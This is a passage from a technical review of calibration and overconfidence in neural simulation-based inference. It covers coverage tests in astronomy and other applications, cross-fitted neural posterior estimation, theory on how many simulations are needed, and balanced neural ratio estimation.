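A scientist who could run the 300 repetitions would still learn less from them than from testing an amortized method. The repetitions measure how well the training procedure works on average, but the posterior for the real observation comes from another run, which may have gone better or worse. An amortized method uses the same network for the test and for the real data.

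Newer sequential methods take much less computation to test. In truncated sequential NPE, each round cuts away the part of the prior that is implausible under the current posterior, then draws parameters from what is left. The network remains valid for every observation simulated from the remaining region, so researchers can test it there as they would an amortized network. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) describes how to run a coverage test after every round without extra simulations or retraining. It focuses on the highest credibility levels because an overconfident posterior would cut away parameter values that should have been kept. Delaunoy, a co-author of the 2021 study, accepts that its warning about untestable sequential methods no longer holds in general. The early rounds still need the most care, because later tests never draw a parameter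 value that an earlier round wrongly removed and so cannot reveal the mistake.

### How far the result reaches

None of the seven problems has more than three inferred parameters. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse overconfidence in higher dimensions but did not test this. Their networks were also small, with at most three transformations in the NPE flows, while some recent applications use 16. Still, overconfidence persisted in later networks, as Laplante and colleagues found in 2026 with standard NPE on SLCP and Lotka–Volterra.

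The study also assumed that the simulator was correct. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows what can happen when it isn't. Networks trained on Astrid, a simulation of how cosmic structure forms, were well calibrated on new Astrid data but mostly overconfident and biased on data from two other simulations, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA.

The wording of the 2021 study became milder over time. An earlier version, *A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2022), called the methods "demonstrably unreliable and dangerous" for scientists who want to constrain parameters, and predicted a "well-founded trust crisis" if nobody addressed the problem. The later version, *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, drops the word "Beware" from its subtitle. Its abstract says that the methods "can yield overconfident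 posterior approximations" and that neglecting the problem may limit where scientists can use them. The central finding is the same in both versions, and the milder wording fits it better, because a method that fails on at least one benchmark needs testing but may still be useful.

### Recent applications with good coverage

Coverage tests are now common in applied work, and many estimators pass them. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Hough and Bloom (2026) trained an amortized NPE network on about 85,000 simulated pairs of stars that periodically block each other's light. The network infers 16 parameters, including masses, radii, temperatures and distance. On 4,999 further systems, the coverage of the 50%, 68%, 90% and 95% intervals was typically within one or two percentage points of the stated level. The main exception was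 the angle that describes the orientation of an elongated orbit, for which coverage was one to three points too low. Hough and Bloom think this angle is hard to calibrate because it has almost no effect on the data when the orbit is nearly circular.

They attribute the other deviations to chance. But with 4,999 systems the standard error is 0.7 points at the 50% level and 0.3 at the 95% level, so a two-point error at the 95% level is probably real, though small. They also tested each parameter separately, which is a more important limitation. As with gravity and drag, such tests can miss errors in how the parameters vary together, and the masses, radii and temperatures of stars are strongly related.

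Hough and Bloom chose the network with the tightest intervals among those that were well calibrated. Some shallower networks had a slightly better validation loss but gave broader posteriors. Because calibration was part of the selection, a scientist who trains a network with default settings may not get the same result.

Other astronomers report similar success. *Quantifying the Milky Way, LMC and their interaction using all-sky kinematics* (2026) finds that the coverage of its NPE network matches the stated levels, and *Cosmology in the Einstein Telescope era* (2026) finds that coverage closely matches them for its ratio estimators, applied to a planned gravitational-wave detector. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Tomographic Weak Lensing Mass Mapping* (2026), which maps matter from the distortion of galaxy images, the intervals are slightly too wide at most levels. The study attributes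 this to the KL divergence that NPE minimizes, which tends to favour wide posteriors. This effect can evidently outweigh the narrowing caused by finite training sets.

Small test sets make some of the good results less certain. *FPCA-Enhanced Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2026) reports a coverage curve that is close to the diagonal below the 80% level and deviates slightly at higher levels. The test used 200 simulations, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at 95% coverage, too large to reliably distinguish 95% from 93%.

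Published results probably also make standard estimators look better than they are. Researchers can change the network and retrain until the coverage curve looks right, and an estimator that never passes a coverage test is less likely to appear in a paper.

### Recent applications with poor coverage

*Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) shows that coverage can depend on the training data. The study models how people move through a room with a virtual environment and infers four parameters, such as their speed and how strongly they follow their neighbours. Coverage was generally too low for networks trained on fixed sets of 3,000 and 30,000 simulations. A network trained in the same way, but with new simulations throughout training (480,000 in total), had almost ideal coverage.

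The third network was trained on more simulations and did not reuse them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. It still shows that 30,000 simulations may not be enough for four parameters, whereas Hough and Bloom got good coverage for 16 parameters with about three times as many. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how many simulations are needed. In the crowd study, when each of 12 people had their own parameters, the estimator was only slightly overconfident about most individuals' parameters but significantly overconfident about the speed and noise they all shared.

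Coverage can also vary between the parameters of one model. *Observing the Peculiar Acceleration of our Solar System with Quasar Proper Motions* (2026) reports good coverage for the three components of the acceleration, which are its main results, but poor coverage for some parameters that the model needs but the researchers do not study. It notes that normalizing flows can be inaccurate near the hard edges of a prior, which makes the coverage test show more overconfidence. *Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically-selected galaxy clusters with Capish* (2026), whose estimator passed its own calibration tests, explains that a flow has trouble reproducing a sudden drop in density because it is continuous. If a coverage curve falls below the diagonal, it is therefore worth checking whether most of the misses come from true values near the edge of the prior.

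The largest shortfall among these recent studies occurred outside the training range. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) presents a single network that handles many statistical models. On 120 test problems of the sizes used in training, its 90% intervals contained 87.5% of the true values and its 95% intervals contained 93%. On 40 problems with larger datasets than it had trained on, the 90% intervals contained only 57%, and on 40 problems with more unknowns they contained 74%. The network still reported these as ordinary 90% intervals, with no sign that the level was wrong. Amortization applies only to the kinds of problem included in the training simulations, and a coverage test that uses the same kinds of simulations has the same limit.

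### Whether scientists use the proposed fixes

Researchers have proposed several ways to make estimators more conservative, including averaging networks, changing the training objective and recalibrating afterwards. Delaunoy wrote in December 2024 that none of these methods was yet in practical use, and hoped that scientists would adopt them as they became better known. Many papers by then reported coverage, but most of those that found overconfidence did not change their algorithm in response. A technical obstacle to adoption was that balancing, one of the simplest fixes, was first developed for NRE, while most applications use NPE with normalizing flows.

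*Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (González-Hernández, Wolfson and Hennawi, 2025) infers two parameters of the early universe from the light of distant quasars. It uses balanced NRE, which adds a penalty to the training objective to make the classifier more cautious. The field's usual analysis, which assumes a Gaussian likelihood, gave clearly overconfident or biased posteriors on 500 test observations. Balanced NRE came close to ideal coverage using simulations that the usual analysis already required.

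This is good evidence that a neural estimator can be better calibrated than the conventional method it replaces. It is weaker evidence that balancing itself helps, because the study did not include ordinary NRE, which might have done as well. González-Hernández and colleagues also trained an NPE network for comparison, and it was clearly overconfident, but they caution that they had not tuned it and that the result does not represent what NPE can achieve. Balanced NRE was also faster to train, taking 1.2 CPU hours compared with 7.9 for NPE, which is a practical reason to choose it.

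*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) adds a calibration step to NRE. The step improved coverage in most of the regions of parameter space that the study examined and removed the worst failures. Even so, the coverage curves were only mostly within 10% of the correct values, a much larger error than the one or two points that Hough and Bloom report for standard NPE.

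Delaunoy's statement that nobody uses such methods is therefore out of date, but adoption still seems to be rare. Most of the recent applications with good coverage used a standard estimator and had no failure to correct. The quasar study did find some miscalibrated parameters, but argued that they could be left uncorrected because the acceleration itself was well calibrated. This is reasonable if one needs only the acceleration, but anyone who reuses the full posterior would also get the miscalibrated parameters.

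## Why training on a fixed set of simulations narrows the posterior, and how cross-fitting corrects it

With unlimited simulations, the NPE objective favours posteriors that are too wide, but with few simulations NPE is often overconfident. Regier attributes this change to the reuse of training data. A network usually goes through the same simulations many times, in passes called epochs, and fits their parameter values more closely each time. Its errors on the training set become smaller than its errors on new data. Because the network learns the width of the posterior from these smaller errors, the posterior becomes too narrow.

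### An objective with no maximum

For a single parameter and a Gaussian estimate with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, the log-density of a training parameter θᵢ is, up to a constant,

$$\log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i) = -\log s_i - \frac{(\theta_i - m_i)^2}{2 s_i^2}$$

If the estimated mean equals θᵢ exactly, the second term is zero and the first grows without limit as sᵢ shrinks. A network that does this for every training pair gets an arbitrarily high training score but is useless on new data, where the true parameter never lies exactly at the estimated mean. Even a small network can do this, since it only has to output a very small standard deviation. Normalizing flows are also flexible enough to concentrate density at the training parameters.

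Overfitting usually does less harm in ordinary regression, where a neural network that fits noisy training values exactly often still predicts new values fairly well. Regier therefore calls overfitting "catastrophic" only when the network also estimates a density.

Laplante and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, which appears well before the widths collapse. The network that would do best on new data has the same expected loss on the training set as on new data. But training selects a network that does at least as well on the training set, so on average its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. To counter this, they train against a worst case near the simulated data, while Regier changes the errors from which the network learns the width.

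### Why the fitted spread is too small

The residual is the difference between the true parameter and the estimated mean. If the means are fixed and all observations share one variance, the Gaussian objective is highest when that variance equals the average squared residual. The reported width is therefore accurate only if these residuals are typical in size of those on new observations.

To see how far the residuals mislead, imagine keeping the training observation xᵢ and drawing a new parameter θ′ᵢ from its true posterior, after training has finished. Regier adapts a result from regression theory to show that, for a given set of training observations,

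$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta'_i - m_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_i - m_i)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i, m_i)$$

The left side, called the optimism of the fit, is the squared error on new parameters minus the squared error on the training parameters. The covariance on the right measures how strongly the estimated mean follows the training value it is supposed to predict.

To prove the identity, let μᵢ be the true posterior mean and write θᵢ − mᵢ as (θᵢ − μᵢ) − (mᵢ − μᵢ). The expected square is the posterior variance, minus twice the covariance of θᵢ and mᵢ, plus the expected squared error of the estimated mean. The expansion for θ′ᵢ is the same except that the covariance is zero, because the network was not trained on θ′ᵢ. The identity requires finite variances but no assumptions about the network or how it is trained.

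Suppose, for example, that a linear regression has one adjustable coefficient for every five training pairs, the true posterior mean is linear in the data, and the true posterior variance is 1 everywhere. The covariance then averages 1/5 = 0.2. The average squared error on the training parameters is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which becomes the reported variance. On new parameters at the same observations, the average squared error is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the reduced chi-square is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

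The nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.8 ≈ 1.75 to each side, while the errors have a standard deviation of √1.2 ≈ 1.10. The interval therefore extends 1.6 standard deviations to each side and covers about 89% of the true values. If the model had the same imperfect mean but the correct posterior variance of 1, coverage would be 93%. With one coefficient for every fifty pairs, the two squared errors are 0.98 and 1.02, and coverage is 94.5%, which few coverage tests could distinguish from 95%.

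### What early stopping can and cannot do

To prevent the widths from collapsing, practitioners usually hold out some simulations and keep the network from the epoch with the highest validation log-likelihood. This rule is sensible, but it can only choose among the networks produced during training, and in NPE each of those has a mean and a width fitted to the same pairs.

Regier followed one training run on the Gaussian problem with 200 parameters. The prior is a standard Gaussian for each parameter, and the simulator adds noise with variance 0.25, so the exact posterior variance is 0.2. With 10,000 training pairs, the estimated means improved until epoch 337, but calibration worsened steadily throughout. Early stopping selected epoch 278, which also had the best test log-likelihood, but at that point the means could still improve and the estimated posteriors were already too narrow. A similar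 network trained only to predict the mean reached a lower error than the NPE run at any epoch.

The choice of loss function seems to explain little of the narrowing. A Gaussian log-density gives more weight to errors where the reported variance is small, so the variance can interfere with fitting the mean. Regier tried two published losses that prevent this, but the reduced chi-square fell only from 1.095 for standard NPE to 1.082 and 1.090. Both losses still fit the variance to residuals from the same training pairs.

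### Cross-fitting

Regier's method, cross-fitted NPE, estimates the mean and the rest of the posterior in separate stages and makes sure that every residual comes from a network that did not train on that pair:

1. Split the N training pairs at random into K equal parts, called folds. The default is ten.
2. For each fold, train M networks on the other K − 1 folds to predict the posterior mean by minimizing squared error, and average their predictions.
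3. For each training pair, compute the residual eᵢ = θᵢ − mᵢ, where mᵢ comes from the networks that did not train on that pair.
4. Train a density network on all N residuals, with xᵢ and mᵢ as inputs, to maximize the average of log q(eᵢ | xᵢ, mᵢ).
5. For a new observation, compute the mean with the networks of one fold and add it to the residual distribution from step 4.

Because mᵢ cannot adjust to a value that its networks were not trained on, the covariance in the optimism identity is zero. The expected squared residual is then the posterior variance plus the squared error of the estimated mean. In the linear example, the fitted variance would be somewhat above 1.2 instead of 0.8, because each mean is now predicted for an observation left out of training, and the training set is slightly smaller. The fitted posterior is wider than the exact one, but its width matches the errors that the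 estimator will make.

Step 5 uses the networks from only one fold, even though those from all ten are available. Averaging over all ten folds would improve the mean, but the residual distribution describes the errors of the less accurate means from step 2, so the posterior would be too wide. Regier considers this acceptable in some applications.

### Results on synthetic problems and gravitational lenses

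Regier compared the two methods on three synthetic problems and an astronomical one, with 10,000 training pairs each. The synthetic problems are the Gaussian one, a 20-parameter problem whose posterior is a mixture of two Gaussians, and a "funnel" in which one of 200 parameters sets the scale of the signal from all the others. The astronomical problem is gravitational lensing, in which a massive object bends the light of a galaxy behind it. The network infers the undistorted source, as 256 pixels, from a distorted image of 64 × 64 pixels, and isn't given the properties of the lens.

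The table gives the results with one mean network per fold (M = 1). "Exact" is the held-out log-likelihood of the true posterior.

| Problem | Density family | Log-likelihood: standard | Cross-fitted | Exact | Reduced chi-square: standard | Cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | −141.3 | −133.9 | −122.8 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian | Flow | −169.7 | −133.9 | −122.8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
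| Funnel | Gaussian | −101.2 | 15.3 | 178.7 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| Funnel | Flow | −59.0 | 38.1 | 178.7 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Mixture | Gaussian | −4.5 | −4.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Mixture | Flow | −3.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Lensing | Flow | 2.6 | 60.1 | Unknown | 1.20 | 1.03 |

Cross-fitting had a higher log-likelihood than standard NPE in every row, but by chi-square, standard NPE was clearly overconfident in only three of the seven rows, about right in three, and too wide in one. With flows on the synthetic problems, early stopping ended training before the widths became too small, and reusing simulations made the means less accurate instead. On the Gaussian problem, the flow's means had a squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for cross-fitting and 0.20 for the exact posterior. Reusing simulations therefore forces a compromise between accurate means and well-calibrated widths, and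 doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

Increasing M to three raised the log-likelihood further, to 84 for the funnel with a flow and 83 for lensing. On the funnel, even ten networks per fold reached only 114 out of a possible 179.

In an ablation on the Gaussian problem, Regier kept the same ensembles of mean networks but computed each pair's residual with networks that had trained on that pair. The means were as accurate as before, but the reduced chi-square rose from 0.99 to 1.15 with the Gaussian family and from 1.00 to 1.16 with the flow. This is the strongest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the two versions differ only in the residuals used to train the density network.

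The same ablation barely changed the log-likelihood, which fell by about 1 from −128.4. For a Gaussian estimate with d parameters, reporting variances that are too small by a common factor χ² costs

$$\frac{d}{2}\left(\chi^2 - 1 - \log \chi^2\right)$$

For d = 200 and χ² = 1.15, this comes to 1.0, as observed. Most of the 12.9-point advantage over standard NPE on this problem therefore comes from better means, which result from training the mean separately and averaging several networks. Held-out residuals mainly correct the width. This also explains why rescaling the widths of a standard network after training fixes its χ² but recovers only 0.4 points of log-likelihood. A scientist who tunes a network on log-likelihood alone could easily miss a 15% error in the variance.

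### Training time and simulation budget

The extra time cross-fitting takes depends on the size of the networks. On the synthetic problems, the mean networks were small enough to train at the same time on one graphics processor. For the Gaussian problem with a flow, Regier reports 80 seconds for cross-fitting and 83 for standard NPE. For lensing, each network occupied the whole processor, and the time rose from 7 minutes to an hour with M = 1 and almost three hours with M = 3. A mixture of 50 standard networks took almost six hours and reached a log-likelihood of only 30.

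The extra training can save time overall if simulations are slow. On the Gaussian problem, cross-fitting with M = 3 did better with 10,000 simulations than standard NPE did with 30,000. If each simulation takes a minute on one processor core, that saves about two weeks of computing. The advantage was largest with 1,000 simulations, where the log-likelihood was −177 with cross-fitting and −240 with standard NPE, and shrank to about one point with 100,000. If ten folds take too long to train, fewer can still help. Two folds gave −132.9 and four gave −129.5, compared with −141.3 for standard NPE.

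### Where the argument is weaker

The case for good calibration is strongest when the density network in step 4 is a Gaussian with its mean fixed at zero. This network cannot move its mean to match each residual, so the best standard deviation for a single residual e is |e|. The objective therefore no longer grows without limit unless a residual is exactly zero. Regier proves that if this objective has a maximum, the reduced chi-square on the training set is exactly 1 at that maximum, and argues from the optimism identity that the result also holds on new data.

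That last step is not quite a proof, because the identity covers the squared residuals, but the chi-square divides them by variances that the density network learned from the same residuals. A network flexible enough to fit individual residuals could still predict variances that are too small for many new observations.

Normalizing flows pose a further difficulty because their mean is not fixed at zero, and they can concentrate density on individual residuals, as in standard NPE. Regier argues informally that early stopping can still leave a flow enough time to learn the width and shape of the residual distribution without making the mean worse, because the mean usually starts near zero, which is already close to the right value.

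The experiments mostly support this. On the Gaussian problem, Regier replaced the tuned flow with a much larger one and removed its regularization, and the chi-square stayed at 0.99, although early stopping had to end training after about four epochs. The funnel is the exception, since the cross-fitted flow's chi-square rose from 1.07 to 1.15 as M went from one to ten, and standard NPE did better on simulation-based calibration. The funnel figures all exclude one of the ten repetitions, in which a single test case far outside the training range dominated the chi-square.

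The method also separates out only the mean. The density network still learns the width and skewness together, so a similar conflict may arise between them. Regier suggests nested cross-fitting as a possible remedy but notes that the computation would grow rapidly.

### When the problem disappears

If simulations run fast enough to generate new ones for every training step, the network never trains on the same pair twice. Its errors during training then have the same distribution as its errors on new data, so standard NPE should not underestimate them. This is consistent with the study of crowd movement, in which the network that received new simulations throughout training had almost ideal coverage.

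The problem can also disappear when there are few parameters relative to the number of simulations. With 10,000 training pairs and two parameters, Regier found practically no difference between standard NPE and cross-fitting on any of the three synthetic problems. On the Gaussian problem, standard NPE was slightly ahead at 50 parameters, and cross-fitting gained 0.9 points at 100 and 12.9 at 200. On the other two problems, cross-fitting gained about one point at just ten parameters. The number of data values grew with the number of parameters in all these tests, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

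Having few parameters does not prevent overconfidence when the simulation budget is also small. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, trained several networks on 768 simulations of an epidemic with two unknown parameters. The 95% intervals from one of them, an NPE network of a common design, contained the true transmission rate in only 68% of 500 tests, but the true recovery rate in 98%. Another network, which minimized a bounded measure of distance between distributions instead of maximizing log-density, produced intervals that contained the two rates in 98% and 100% of tests. This result is consistent with the unbounded log-density objective causing the undercoverage, but the networks also represented the posterior differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

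### How many simulations theory calls for

Cross-fitting gets more out of a fixed number of simulations, but a scientist still has to choose that number. The oldest guarantee, that NPE recovers the exact posterior with unlimited simulations, doesn't help with this choice. *AIM* (2026) proves a careful version of it, in which the average KL divergence goes to zero as the number of simulations grows, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. One condition of the theorem is that a fixed function with a finite average bounds the loss for every possible setting of the weights, which rules out widths that shrink to zero.

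Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, derived a rate. Suppose that the real dataset has n data points, which the analyst reduces to d_s summary statistics to infer d_θ parameters. The exact posterior typically narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so NPE's own error has to shrink at least that fast or it will dominate the answer. If NPE learns as fast as any method can for a posterior density with smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the number of simulations must grow at least as

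$$N \gtrsim n^{(2\beta + d_\theta + d_s)/(2\beta)}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. More parameters or summaries raise the exponent, and a smoother posterior lowers it.

For n = 1,000 data points, five parameters, ten summaries and β = 10, the exponent is 1.75 and the formula gives 178,000 simulations. Frazier and colleagues point out that this is far more than the roughly 10,000 that NPE users often consider enough. However, the figure omits an unknown constant and the log n factor in their bound, which is about 7 here. It also depends heavily on β, which nobody can measure for a realistic simulator. With β = 5, the formula gives 32 million. If the posterior's smoothness β is at least 15, the total number of parameters and summaries, the exponent is at most 1.5 and about 32,000 simulations are enough by the same count. If the chosen family contains the exact posterior and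 is simple, such as a mixture of a few Gaussians, the requirement falls to about n log n, or 7,000.

The assumption that NPE learns at the best possible rate is also unproved for the networks people use. Frazier and colleagues knew of no such result for neural networks or normalizing flows and justified the assumption by how accurate these models are in practice. *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching* (2025) comes closer by proving that flow matching, a way of training continuous flows, learns certain classes of densities at optimal rates. But the proof needs a smoothness constraint that practitioners typically do not enforce, puts no upper limit on network size, and ignores optimization error. Such theorems do not address Regier's mechanism because it depends on the path the optimization takes.

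Li and Tang prove a rate, rather than assume one, for specific network classes that learn the summaries and the posterior together. The number of simulations needed grows only as a power of n, whereas a standard analysis that ignored the structure of the data would suggest exponential growth. In their simplest large-sample case, with one parameter and one-dimensional data points, the power is 3.5. For 1,000 data points, that would mean about 30 billion simulations, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than is practical. This upper bound shows that the number need not grow exponentially, but it is too loose for planning. It also applies to training with their bounded distance measure, so it does not guarantee anything for standard NPE.

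### Do the rates help in practice?

Frazier and colleagues tested their rule on a model of microscopic flaws in steel, with three parameters and four summaries. For 1,000 data points, they trained NPE on four budgets and checked how often its intervals contained the true rate at which flaws occur:

| Simulations | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 100% |
| About 7,000 (n log n) | 87% | 99% |
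| About 32,000 (n^1.5) | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 (n²) | 80% | 95% |

Coverage approached the stated levels as the simulation budget grew, and most of the improvement came by n^1.5 simulations, as the theory suggests for a smooth posterior. In another model, which had seven summaries and four parameters, n^1.5 simulations were not enough for one difficult parameter, and reliable coverage seemed to require n². This agrees with the prediction that extra dimensions require more simulations.

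Here, too few simulations made the intervals too wide, which seems to contradict the pattern in earlier tests. Part of the explanation is that Frazier and colleagues tested a single true value, 100, near the middle of a prior that runs from 30 to 200. If an estimator ignored the data, its intervals would always contain that value. But the posteriors from small simulation budgets were also wider than a reference posterior from approximate Bayesian computation. Scarce simulations can make a posterior either too wide or too narrow. A network that stops training before it has learned much gives a posterior close to the prior, while one that keeps fitting the same few pairs gives a narrow posterior. In the same steel model with 100 data points and 100 simulations, the 80% interval for another parameter contained the true value 26% of the time.

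More simulations also help only up to a point. In the four-parameter model with 5,000 data points, raising the number of simulations from about 350,000 to 25 million left the estimated KL divergence from the exact posterior at about 1.8. Some of that may be measurement error, because the reference posterior was an approximation. In a time-series example from Frazier and colleagues, where the model could hardly produce the observation, extra simulations did not bring NPE any closer to the exact posterior.

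The rates are therefore more useful for comparisons than for choosing the number of simulations. Under the n^1.5 rule, doubling the number of data points requires about 2.8 times as many simulations, and including an uninformative summary statistic also raises the number needed. To choose a number, researchers can add simulations until the results stabilize. *Robust Simulation-Based Inference in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) did this and found that the posterior shrank as simulations were added but stopped changing at about 50,000, and concluded that 100,000 were enough.

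A stable posterior width is weak evidence that the simulation budget is large enough, because the posterior can settle in the wrong place or at the wrong width. Plotting held-out log-likelihood and coverage against the budget is a safer check. On Regier's Gaussian problem, standard NPE still gained more than four points of log-likelihood between 30,000 and 100,000 simulations, and it ended about two points short of the exact posterior.

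## Balancing the classifier so that it errs towards caution

Cross-fitting requires training many networks on the same simulations. In 2022, Delaunoy and colleagues proposed a much simpler change for NRE, adding a penalty to the classifier's loss. It takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computation. In their experiments, the resulting method, balanced NRE, was conservative on every problem and at every simulation budget, but the theorems behind it do not explain why.

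### The balance condition

The NRE classifier trains on equal numbers of matched and shuffled pairs. Write d̂(θ, x) for the network's estimate of the probability that a pair is matched, and d(θ, x) for the best possible output. A classifier is balanced if its average output on matched pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\big[\hat d(\theta,x)\big] = 1$$

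Since half the pairs are matched, this is the same as requiring an average output of 0.5 over all pairs. A classifier that averages 0.7 on matched pairs and 0.3 on shuffled ones is balanced. A classifier that returns 0.5 for every pair is also balanced, and the posterior estimate it gives is just the prior.

The optimal classifier is balanced too. Let m(θ, x) = p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x), so that the left side of the condition is the integral of m × d̂ over all pairs. The optimal output is d = p(θ, x)/m, so m × d = p(θ, x), which integrates to 1. Because the condition doesn't exclude the optimal classifier, balanced NRE has the same solution as ordinary NRE when simulations are unlimited.

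In practice, the condition enters training as a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}[\hat d\,] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}[\hat d\,] - 1\Big)^2$$

Here 𝓛 is the usual cross-entropy loss, the average of −log d̂ on matched pairs plus the average of −log(1 − d̂) on shuffled pairs. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Delaunoy and colleagues recommend 100 as a default. Training repeats four steps until the loss stops improving:

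1. Draw a batch of pairs, half of them matched and half shuffled. The experiments used 256 pairs per batch.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the batch.
3. Average the outputs on each half, add the two averages, subtract 1, square the result and multiply it by λ.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the sum of steps 2 and 3.

### What the theorems prove

The argument that balance leads to caution rests on an inequality for matched pairs:

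$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\,d/\hat d\,\big] \ge 1$$

The proof is short. If d̂ is balanced, then m × d̂ is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is itself a probability density over pairs. The KL divergence from p(θ, x) to this density can't be negative. Because p(θ, x)/m = d, that divergence is the average of log(d/d̂) over matched pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log(d/\hat d\,)\big] \ge 0$$

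By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of the average of d/d̂ is therefore also at least zero, so the average itself is at least 1. Applying the same steps to 1 − d̂ gives a second theorem, that the average of (1 − d)/(1 − d̂) over shuffled pairs is at least 1.

Delaunoy and colleagues interpret the two theorems to mean that a balanced classifier tends to return smaller values than it should on matched pairs and larger values than it should on shuffled pairs. Both tendencies would move the outputs towards 0.5 and the estimated ratios towards 1. If this shift occurred for every pair, the estimated density would be too low wherever the exact posterior is above the prior, and too high wherever it is below. The estimate would then lie between the prior and the exact posterior, and would be wider than it needs to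 be.

### A balanced classifier can be overconfident

However, the theorems hold only on average and don't imply the same result for individual pairs. Suppose the parameter is the position of a hidden switch, which is up or down with equal probability, and the data are the reading of a lamp that shows the position correctly 80% of the time. The switch and the lamp agree with probability 0.8 in a matched pair and 0.5 in a shuffled pair.

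| | Switch and lamp agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matched pairs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of shuffled pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal output d | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Another balanced output d̂ | 0.700 | 0.129 |

The outputs in the last row average 0.586 on matched pairs and 0.414 on shuffled pairs, so the classifier is balanced. It also satisfies both theorems, with averages of 1.15 and 1.05. But it gives ratios of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the position that the lamp shows and 0.129/0.871 = 0.15 for the other. Multiplying by the prior and normalizing gives the position that the lamp shows a probability of 0.94, but the correct probability is 0.8. A nominal 90% credible region then contains only that position and has 80% coverage.

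The inequality does not exclude this classifier because it measures the size of the error and not its direction. The KL divergence in the proof is positive for every balanced classifier except the optimal one, whether the classifier is underconfident or overconfident. In this example, returning 0.5 for everything gives an average d/d̂ of 1.10, and the overconfident classifier gives 1.15. The overconfident classifier's d/d̂ is 0.88 when switch and lamp agree, but rises to 2.22 when they disagree because the classifier gives far too little probability to the true position. Wrongly excluding the true parameter therefore raises the average, even though a higher average was supposed to indicate caution.

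Any ratio estimator whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1 can satisfy the balance condition without any change to its posterior if all its ratios are multiplied by the right constant. As the constant grows from zero towards infinity, every output rises from 0 towards 1 and the sum in the condition rises from 0 towards 2, so at some value the sum is exactly 1. Normalizing the posterior then cancels the constant, so the credible regions and their coverage stay the same. In the example, normalized ratios for a posterior of 0.94 would be 1.88 and 0.12, which give a sum of 0.92, and multiplying both by 1.24 balances the classifier.

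With unlimited simulations, minimizing the cross-entropy would rule out this classifier, since its loss is 1.37 and the optimal classifier's is 1.28. But with few simulations, which is when a scientist needs protection against overconfidence, the cross-entropy on the training set is a poor estimate of the expected loss.

Balance alone can't guarantee conservative coverage, partly because the smallest credible region depends on how one expresses the parameter. In Delaunoy's example, the parameter has a standard Gaussian distribution. The smallest 95% region for its exponential runs from 0.03 to 5.23, but exponentiating the ends of the parameter's own smallest 95% region gives roughly 0.14 to 7. He points out that re-expressing a parameter can therefore turn a conservative estimator into an overconfident one. Re-expressing it doesn't affect whether the classifier is balanced, because the ratio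 of likelihood to evidence stays the same.

The 2022 paper concedes part of this, noting that the theorems guarantee nothing about a single inference and apply only if the classifier is exactly balanced, which a classifier trained with a penalty rarely is. In his later thesis, Delaunoy goes further and writes that the theorems "only give intuition", because they are not about coverage and involve averages of ratios, which are not the same as ratios of averages.

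### Conservative on six benchmarks

The evidence for balancing therefore comes mainly from experiments. Delaunoy and colleagues compared NRE with balanced NRE on six of the seven problems from their earlier coverage study, leaving out stellar streams. They used the same range of budgets and credibility levels as before, set λ = 100 for balanced NRE, and measured coverage on 10,000 new pairs.

Ordinary NRE was often overconfident, especially at small simulation budgets. Balanced NRE had average coverage at or above the stated level on every problem and at every budget. As the number of simulations increased, the coverage of both methods approached the stated level, though ordinary NRE could approach it from above or below.

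These curves are averages over five networks, so a single network could still have been overconfident somewhere. Delaunoy and colleagues also list the method's performance with many parameters as an open question.

The added caution costs some information. At small budgets, balanced NRE assigned a lower log-density to the true parameters than NRE did, although it still did better than the prior, and the gap closed as the budget grew. To find out where the loss came from, Delaunoy and colleagues split the average squared distance between the true parameter θ* and a draw from the estimated posterior:

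$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p(\theta\mid x)}\big[(\theta-\theta^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p(\theta\mid x)}\big[(\theta-\bar\theta)^2\big] + (\bar\theta-\theta^*)^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the estimated posterior, and the second is the squared error of its mean θ̄. Balanced NRE had at least as much variance as NRE on every problem, as intended. The squared error of the mean also rose slightly, as one would expect if the penalty draws the estimate towards the prior. More simulations reduced both differences.

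### How strong to make the penalty

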